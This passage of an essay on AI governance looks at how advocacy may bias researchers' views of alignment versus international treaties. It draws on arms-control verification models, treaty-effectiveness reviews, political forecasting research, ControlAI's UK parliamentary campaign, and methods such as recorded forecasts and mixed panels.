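Studies of working professionals are more realistic but less able to separate cause from selection. Spamann cites research by Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues showing that practising lawyers' predictions about their own cases favour their clients. However, lawyers have some choice about which side to work for. Someone who thinks injured workers usually deserve to win may choose to represent them, and would have made similar predictions in any other job.

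*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a field study of pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. The researchers asked both sides which other school districts were comparable to their own. The choice of districts matters because a union can cite those that pay well to justify a higher salary, and a board can cite those that don't to justify a lower one. The researchers found that each side's idea of fairness was biased in its own favour.

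Arguments about AI treaties have a similar structure. Nobody has negotiated a treaty to limit advanced AI, so people have to decide which past agreements such a treaty would resemble. An advocate might compare it with the ban on biological weapons or the agreement to protect the ozone layer, and a sceptic with failed attempts to limit greenhouse gases. Each comparison could be reasonable, but the choice of examples may already determine whether someone thinks a treaty is feasible.

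Autor notes that the teachers study wasn't an experiment, that some other factor could explain the pattern, and that negotiators may have named districts that helped their case without believing they were comparable. People in AI safety could also choose examples strategically, especially in public.

### Would each group overrate its own route?

If arguing for something makes people believe in it, each group in AI safety should overestimate what its own work can achieve. Suppose that doubling the effort would really solve 6% of the remaining problem in both alignment and coordination, and that people overestimate their own field by a factor *k* but judge the other field correctly. With *k* = 1.5, the estimates would be:

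| | Alignment | Coordination | Alignment relative to coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 6% | 6% | 1 |
| Ruth | 9% | 6% | 1.5 |
| Martin | 6% | 9% | 0.67 |

Ruth's ratio is 2.25 times Martin's, or *k*². Each thinks their own field is clearly more promising, although each makes only one moderate mistake.

But Ruth is right about coordination in this example. Overrating alignment can explain why she prefers it, but not why she would call coordination hopeless, which was Grace's complaint. To explain that, Ruth's work would also have to lower her opinion of coordination. If she also divided her estimate for coordination by 1.5, and Martin did the same with alignment, their ratios would differ by a factor of about five.

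The experiments don't show whether this second mistake would occur, because their participants were direct opponents. If the government wins a court case, the defendant loses, so anyone who overestimates one side's chances also underestimates the other's. Alignment and coordination, however, can both succeed. Ruth has a reason to disparage coordination when the two compete for a funder's fixed budget, or when someone asks why she isn't working on a treaty. At other times she might judge it quite favorably.

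The surveys so far don't clearly support even the simpler prediction, since the national security practitioners did not favour their own kind of work. Martin's need for access could also cancel out any tendency to overrate his own field. So the prediction should be most accurate for people who openly campaign for one approach, and least accurate for people who are rewarded at work for sounding moderate.

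### Listing the weaknesses in your own case

Warning people about bias doesn't seem to reduce it much. In two of Spamann's semesters, half the students first read a reminder that they had been advocates and should now answer as neutral observers. The gap between the two sides was 26 points with the reminder and 31 without it. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a useful effect, but they provide no evidence of one.

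Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, had more success with a different approach. They gave the motorcycle case to 49 pairs of business students. After reading it, half the students received a note saying that people in disputes often overlook the weaknesses in their own case, and had to list the weaknesses in theirs. In the pairs who did not do this, the motorcyclist's prediction of the award was on average about $21,800 higher than the driver's. In the pairs who listed weaknesses, the difference was about $4,700, and 4% failed to settle, compared with 35% of the other pairs.

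In the researchers' earlier work, just telling people about the bias had not reduced it. Those people expected the other side to be biased but seemed to think they were immune. AI safety researchers who have read about motivated reasoning could easily react the same way, with Ruth noticing that Martin's need for access might bias him and Martin noticing the same about Ruth's shares.

In the equivalent exercise, Ruth would write down the main reasons alignment research might fail before comparing it with a treaty, and Martin would write down why governments might refuse to sign. This takes so little effort that a funder could require it in every grant application. Listing weaknesses could, however, make an unbiased person too pessimistic. In the experiment, it brought the two sides' predictions closer together, but that does not show that the predictions became more accurate.

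### An experiment on AI researchers

Experimenters could test this directly without requiring anyone to change careers. They could recruit technical and policy researchers and randomly assign each person to spend an hour writing the best case for funding either alignment or an international agreement. Everyone would receive the same background reading. After writing, they would privately estimate how much progress each effort would make if its resources doubled.

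If people who had argued for alignment gave it higher estimates, this would show that making the case for a field can change AI researchers' judgments about it. Their estimates for the agreement would show whether they also rate the alternative lower. Comparing technical and policy researchers who wrote the same case would show how much of the difference between them remains after an hour arguing for the same side, but it couldn't separate the effects of their training from their reasons for choosing it.

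The main difficulty is finding enough people. The experimenters would need roughly 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a quarter of a standard deviation, about the size found among debaters. That is nearly half of everyone working full-time in AI safety. They could recruit fewer safety researchers by asking each person to argue about several different proposals, as the debaters did, or by including machine learning students who haven't yet chosen a career. The students would be especially useful if the experimenters contacted them again five years later, when some would be working on alignment and others would have left the field.

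## Whether knowing politics improves feasibility judgments, and how to check them

Ruth could try to correct her judgment of how feasible coordination is by studying international relations, which covers agreements between states. She would learn things most engineers don't know, but she might not become more hopeful about a treaty or make better forecasts.

### Whether institutions change what states do

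Robert Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984) is a standard account of how governments can cooperate when nobody has the power to enforce their promises. Keohane assumes governments are selfish. In his account, they miss even deals that would benefit all of them, because each is unsure what the others are doing and every new bargain takes time and effort. An international institution can reduce both problems. Its rules define what counts as cheating, its staff collect information about who is complying, and its regular meetings make the next agreement easier to negotiate. A government that breaks one promise also damages its reputation in other negotiations. In the repeated game, where each side holds back until the other builds, an institution would make cheating easier to notice and future rounds more valuable.

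John Mearsheimer denied that institutions do much of this. In *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994), he argued that they mostly reflect the interests of the most powerful states, which ignore them when it matters. He also thought governments care about who gains more from a deal as well as whether they gain at all, since a rival could turn a larger gain into military strength. He objected that the evidence for institutions came largely from economics, where cheating is less likely to be fatal. Keohane and Lisa Martin replied the following year that if institutions have so little effect, it is hard to explain why governments spend so much on them.

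A student who read only Keohane might become more hopeful about an AI agreement, and one who read only Mearsheimer might give up on it. Someone who read both would at least have better questions to ask, such as whether the US and China would each accept a limit that left the other slightly ahead.

### Why arms control is rare

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that distrust only partly explains why rivals can't agree to limit weapons, though an engineer may assume it is the whole explanation. A government can let inspectors in to prove it isn't cheating, and with good enough inspections neither side needs to trust the other. But inspectors also learn other things, and someone who checks a base for banned missiles may learn how to attack it.

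Their model has one state that might secretly arm and another that watches it. Each period, a secret attempt to arm succeeds with probability λ, and monitoring catches an unsuccessful attempt with probability τ. Let *S* be the value that a deal creates and that the watching state can offer as a reward for complying, *G* the advantage of being newly armed over being caught and punished, *k* the cost of trying, and δ the weight placed on the next period. The first state will comply if

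δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*

The left side is the reward it can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain, minus the cost.

As an invented example, let *S* = 10, *G* = 50 and *k* = 1, with δ close enough to 1 to ignore. If a secret attempt has a 10% chance of success, monitoring has to catch at least a third of unsuccessful attempts to support a deal. If the chance of success is 20%, it has to catch at least 87.5% of them. Suppose also that inspections good enough to catch more than 60% would reveal so many military secrets that the first state would refuse them. Inspections that catch between a third and 60% would then support a deal in the slower case (10%), but no acceptable level of inspection would in the faster case (20%).

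Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in several arms races that together account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count, but failed to limit armies and air forces, partly because Britain feared that inspectors would discover how few supplies it had. Iraq obstructed inspectors in the 1990s, although it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, because it thought the United States would use their findings to overthrow Saddam Hussein.

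The same trade-off nearly prevented the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet land-based intermediate-range missiles. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it couldn't accept them itself. Negotiators later agreed on narrower inspections, including a sensor at one factory that could show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles. Neither government had to become less hostile for this to work, but Soviet leaders did have to decide that their generals were exaggerating the risk.

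Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be safer at civilian sites that hold few military secrets, which is hopeful for AI because civilian companies own most large data centres. But they also expect limits to be harder to verify when a banned activity looks like a permitted one, as a forbidden training run might.

Some security specialists are much more pessimistic. In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025) argues that meaningful arms control is impossible because the United States wants stability while its rivals want to upset it. In Coe and Vaynman's model, however, a state with hostile aims will still comply if it expects to be caught. A paper from Trachtenberg's institute, the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), raises a more difficult problem for the model. It argues that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms control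 process. If cheating has no consequences, catching it doesn't deter anyone. So someone who knows a lot about arms control can be as pessimistic about a treaty as any computer scientist.

### How often treaties achieve their aims

After governments sign a treaty, it still has to work. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) reviews the quantitative research on treaties' effects. One of the researchers explains in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work* that they searched about 24,000 records and found 224 relevant studies. Only 82 reported their results in enough detail to combine statistically, and these covered 53 treaties.

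The review found that trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. It found no significant effect in the intended direction for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian problems, the sea or security. This fits Mearsheimer's suspicion that economic cooperation is a poor guide to other kinds of cooperation, although he was thinking mainly about war.

Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that, outside trade and finance, the only design choice linked to better results was an enforcement mechanism, such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Provisions for complaints, oversight or transparency made no clear difference. Treaties also seemed to achieve less when more countries negotiated them, perhaps because negotiators weaken the text until everyone can accept it. That would favour an AI agreement among the few countries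 that build advanced systems or make the chips.

Adding sanctions to an AI treaty might help less than these results suggest, because governments may accept sanctions mainly in treaties they already intended to obey. Poor data can also hide a treaty's effect. *Experimentally Testing the Effectiveness of Human Rights Treaties* points out that standards for reporting abuses have changed over time, which biases the usual measures of human rights. If monitors become stricter, a country can appear to get worse after joining a treaty even though its conduct hasn't changed.

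The review also covered only treaties with more than two parties, so it left out the American-Soviet missile treaty and would leave out an agreement between just the US and China. I would still want Ruth to know the review's results, because assuming that a signed treaty will work is also a mistake. She could learn from these studies how agreements succeed or fail and how often they have worked, without being pushed toward optimism.

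### Whether political experts predict better

Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) is the best-known test of whether political expertise improves forecasts. Over roughly two decades, Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. They typically gave a probability to each of three outcomes, such as a country's defence spending rising, falling or staying about the same. Tetlock asked them about their own specialities and about other subjects, on which they were informed outsiders.

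Specialists forecast about as accurately as informed outsiders. Both did better than undergraduates who had read only a short briefing, but they struggled to beat a rule that gave every outcome the same probability. Simple statistical rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue, were more accurate than most of the people. Knowing something about politics therefore helped, but knowing more than an attentive newspaper reader seemed to add little. An AI researcher who regularly reads history may already have most of the benefit.

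How forecasters thought mattered more to their accuracy than their profession or experience. Those who explained events with one big idea forecast less accurately than those who combined several ideas and changed their minds more easily. The first group did especially badly at long-range forecasts in their own speciality, apparently because they used their extra knowledge to defend the big idea. An engineer who reduces everything to the prisoner's dilemma or a political scientist who thinks only power matters could make this mistake.

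Political science may still be useful for judging an AI treaty. Tetlock tested predictions of events, which is different from understanding how institutions work. A scholar who can't predict whether the US and China will sign anything by 2032 may still know that they are more likely to accept a sensor that reveals little than inspectors who can go anywhere.

A tractability judgment draws on both kinds of knowledge. It includes a forecast of what governments will do anyway, and Tetlock's results suggest that Martin has little advantage over Ruth in making that forecast. It also includes an estimate of how much extra effort would change the outcome, which depends on what people would do with that effort. Martin may well be better at making this estimate, but Tetlock's results don't show whether he is.

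### The campaign in the British parliament

ControlAI's campaign in Britain was a small test of what people in AI safety expect from politicians. The group wrote to MPs and members of the House of Lords without introductions, met about 60 of them, and persuaded 20 to sign a statement about the risk of extinction from AI. Gabriel Alfour said this greatly surprised the AI safety people he told.

How wrong they were depends on what they had expected, and nobody seems to have recorded it. Someone who expected 5% of those meetings to produce a signature would have predicted three, while someone who expected 25% would have predicted 15. If the true rate were 5%, 20 or more signatures would almost never happen, but at 25% they would happen about one time in ten. Both people might remember being surprised, so that memory wouldn't show which rate they had expected.

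The campaign had since grown to 125 parliamentary signatories by 5 May 2026, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures, according to lgonza in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. About three staff had held more than 160 briefing meetings. Among those who did not already support the campaign when they met ControlAI, about 48.5% signed, and ControlAI (2026) also gives a figure of about one in two. Dividing 125 signatories by 160 meetings would give a success rate of 78%, which is too high because some people signed without a meeting.

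This is good evidence that many British politicians will listen to a blunt argument about extinction, at least if they have agreed to a meeting. It is weaker evidence about those who never replied. About 46 of the 93 signatories at Westminster are MPs, or 7% of the Commons, and the rest are in the Lords.

Politicians' support for ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* is much weaker evidence about a treaty. The statement asks the UK to keep its promise of binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems, and does not mention an international agreement. A politician could sign it and still expect China to refuse any limit. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, argues that an American ban wouldn't be enough on its own, and that an international policy would also be needed to prevent other countries from building superintelligence.

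A letter of 11 September 2026 was a closer test of support for a treaty. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a ban on superintelligence and to use Britain's presidency of the G20 next year to seek an international agreement. The signatories included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. The government replied that the bill they supported was not the right approach.

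ControlAI drafted that bill, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it on 8 September. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, the bill would oblige the government to seek a global ban, but bills from individual MPs very rarely become law. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* also expects little progress without government support. ControlAI has had far less contact with ministers, who negotiate treaties. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza counted 530 meetings between ministers and the AI industry or its supporters, and about one with ControlAI.

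Earlier campaigns that won politicians' signatures have had very different results. In 2005, Friends of the Earth began a campaign for a climate law that won the support of 412 MPs, and Parliament passed the Climate Change Act three years later. Zero Hour, a newer climate campaign, has won the support of 246 parliamentarians since 2020, nearly twice as many as ControlAI, but is still campaigning for its bill. We can't use the eight campaigns in lgonza's post to estimate how often signatures lead to laws, because lgonza deliberately chose well-known and fairly successful ones.

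To see how little the signatures should change an estimate, suppose someone starts with a 5% chance of a treaty by 2035. She thinks a campaign this successful had a 90% chance of happening in a world that is heading for a treaty, and a 60% chance in a world that isn't. Her estimate should rise to

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.6) = 0.045 / 0.615 ≈ 7%

Someone who had been sure that politicians would laugh at the subject should revise their judgment more, because the campaign contradicts one of their reasons for pessimism.

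### Disclosing interests

If neither technical nor political training guarantees good judgment, people who rely on these judgments need ways to check them. The easiest is to ask advisers what they stand to gain. The post about ControlAI prominently discloses that its authors belong to a group that works with ControlAI and that they let ControlAI comment on a draft.

However, disclosing incentives can make judgments less accurate. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar that they could see only briefly from a distance. Each person received a suggestion from an adviser who had a better view. The experimenters paid some advisers more when the estimates were accurate, and others more when the estimates were high. Advisers in the second group gave higher suggestions, and even higher ones when the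 estimators knew about their incentive. The estimators discounted the advice after a disclosure, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so their estimates became less accurate.

The researchers suggested two reasons. An adviser who expects listeners to discount her advice may exaggerate to offset it, and one who has disclosed a conflict of interest may feel freer to exaggerate. Suppose the true chance of an agreement is 10%, and Ruth's shares lead her to say 8%. If she discloses the shares, she feels free to say 4%. A funder who adds 2 points to correct for her bias ends up at 6%, which is further from the truth than the 8% he would have believed if he hadn't known about the shares.

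An AI researcher has a reputation to protect and will meet the same funders again, so the effect may be smaller outside the laboratory. If the researcher kept the interest secret, the funder could not look for the bias. But a funder should not treat disclosure as a correction, and it works better alongside evidence that others can check. Readers of the ControlAI post, for example, can check its figures for each campaign and judge whether it compares like with like.

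### Writing forecasts down

Ruth and Martin could also record their forecasts before anyone knows the answers. A treaty in 2035 is too far away to provide feedback, but many smaller events could come before it. They could estimate the chance that MPs approve Sobel's bill at its second reading, scheduled for 13 November 2026. In September, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced bills in the US Congress to ban superintelligence. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that both went to committees. Ruth and Martin could estimate whether either committee will vote on its bill by the end of 2027.

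Congress also has known voting thresholds. A bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a presidential veto usually takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks narrower measures, such as whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reports, might attract very large majorities. People could test this claim within a few years.

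Technical forecasts would be just as useful. For example, engineers could try to hide a large training run from inspectors who can see only electricity and chip records, and both researchers could predict how often the inspectors would find it.

A common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the probability someone gave and the result, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose Ruth gives each of ten political steps a 5% chance and Martin gives each a 40% chance:

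| Steps that happen, out of ten | Ruth's average score | Martin's average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.22 |

Ruth scores better if one or two steps happen, and Martin scores better if three do. The difference is small, so they would need many questions, about events that don't all depend on the same election, before anyone could learn much about either of them from the scores.

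The steps also need to bear on the treaty. Ruth and Martin should say beforehand how each result would change their estimates of its chances. Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 20% chance that a committee approves one of the American bills. She puts the chance of a treaty at 12% with approval and 2% without it, so her present estimate is 4% (0.2 × 12% + 0.8 × 2%). Martin thinks approval is 50% likely and puts the chance of a treaty at 25% with approval and 5% without it, so his present estimate is 15%. If the committee rejects the bill, the gap between them shrinks from 11 points to 3. If the committee approves it, the gap grows to 13, even though both estimates rise.

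Measuring how much more advocacy would achieve requires varying the amount of advocacy. ControlAI could list the MPs it has never contacted, randomly choose half of them, and invite only that half to a briefing. A year later, it could compare how often the two groups had spoken or voted in favour of limits on AI. Because MPs talk to one another, the briefing would also have some effect on those who weren't invited, so the comparison might understate its effect. The comparison would still be better evidence of what advocacy achieves than a count of signatures.

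### Mixed panels and structured disagreement

A funder who asks ten alignment researchers about a treaty may learn little more than by asking one. They have read the same essays and may share the same mistakes. If each person's estimate is typically off by 10 points, and the correlation between any two people's errors is *r*, the typical error of the average of *n* people is

10 × √((1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*)

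When ten people's errors have a correlation of 0.6, the average of their estimates is typically off by 8.0 points. With two people and a correlation of 0.2, it is typically off by about 7.7. One engineer and one treaty scholar could therefore do slightly better than ten engineers, if the pair's errors are that much less correlated.

The members of a mixed panel should write down their own estimates before they talk, or the most admired person may decide the result. They should then explain the parts they know best. Ruth can tell the panel what a sensor on a chip could detect, Martin can say which ministry would object to it, and both can revise their estimates. The panel would be less useful if everyone on it depended on the same funder, even if their degrees were in different fields.

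People can spend weeks in structured debate and barely change their estimates. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. They spent about eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing about the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) reports that the worried group's median estimate fell from about 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' median stayed close to 0.1%.

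The two sides understood each other's arguments fairly well by the end, and their forecasts for the next few years were often similar. They disagreed mostly about the longer term and about how much evidence an unusual claim needs. The researchers looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would bring the two sides closer together, but the answers to even the best ones would have closed only a small part of the gap.

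Two small groups arguing about extinction are an imperfect guide to how Ruth and Martin would get on. The pair's disagreement about a treaty may be easier to narrow, because people could soon test parts of it. For example, engineers and former negotiators could work together to test a prototype sensor and see whether inspectors can use it to learn how a chip is being used without exposing a company's secrets.
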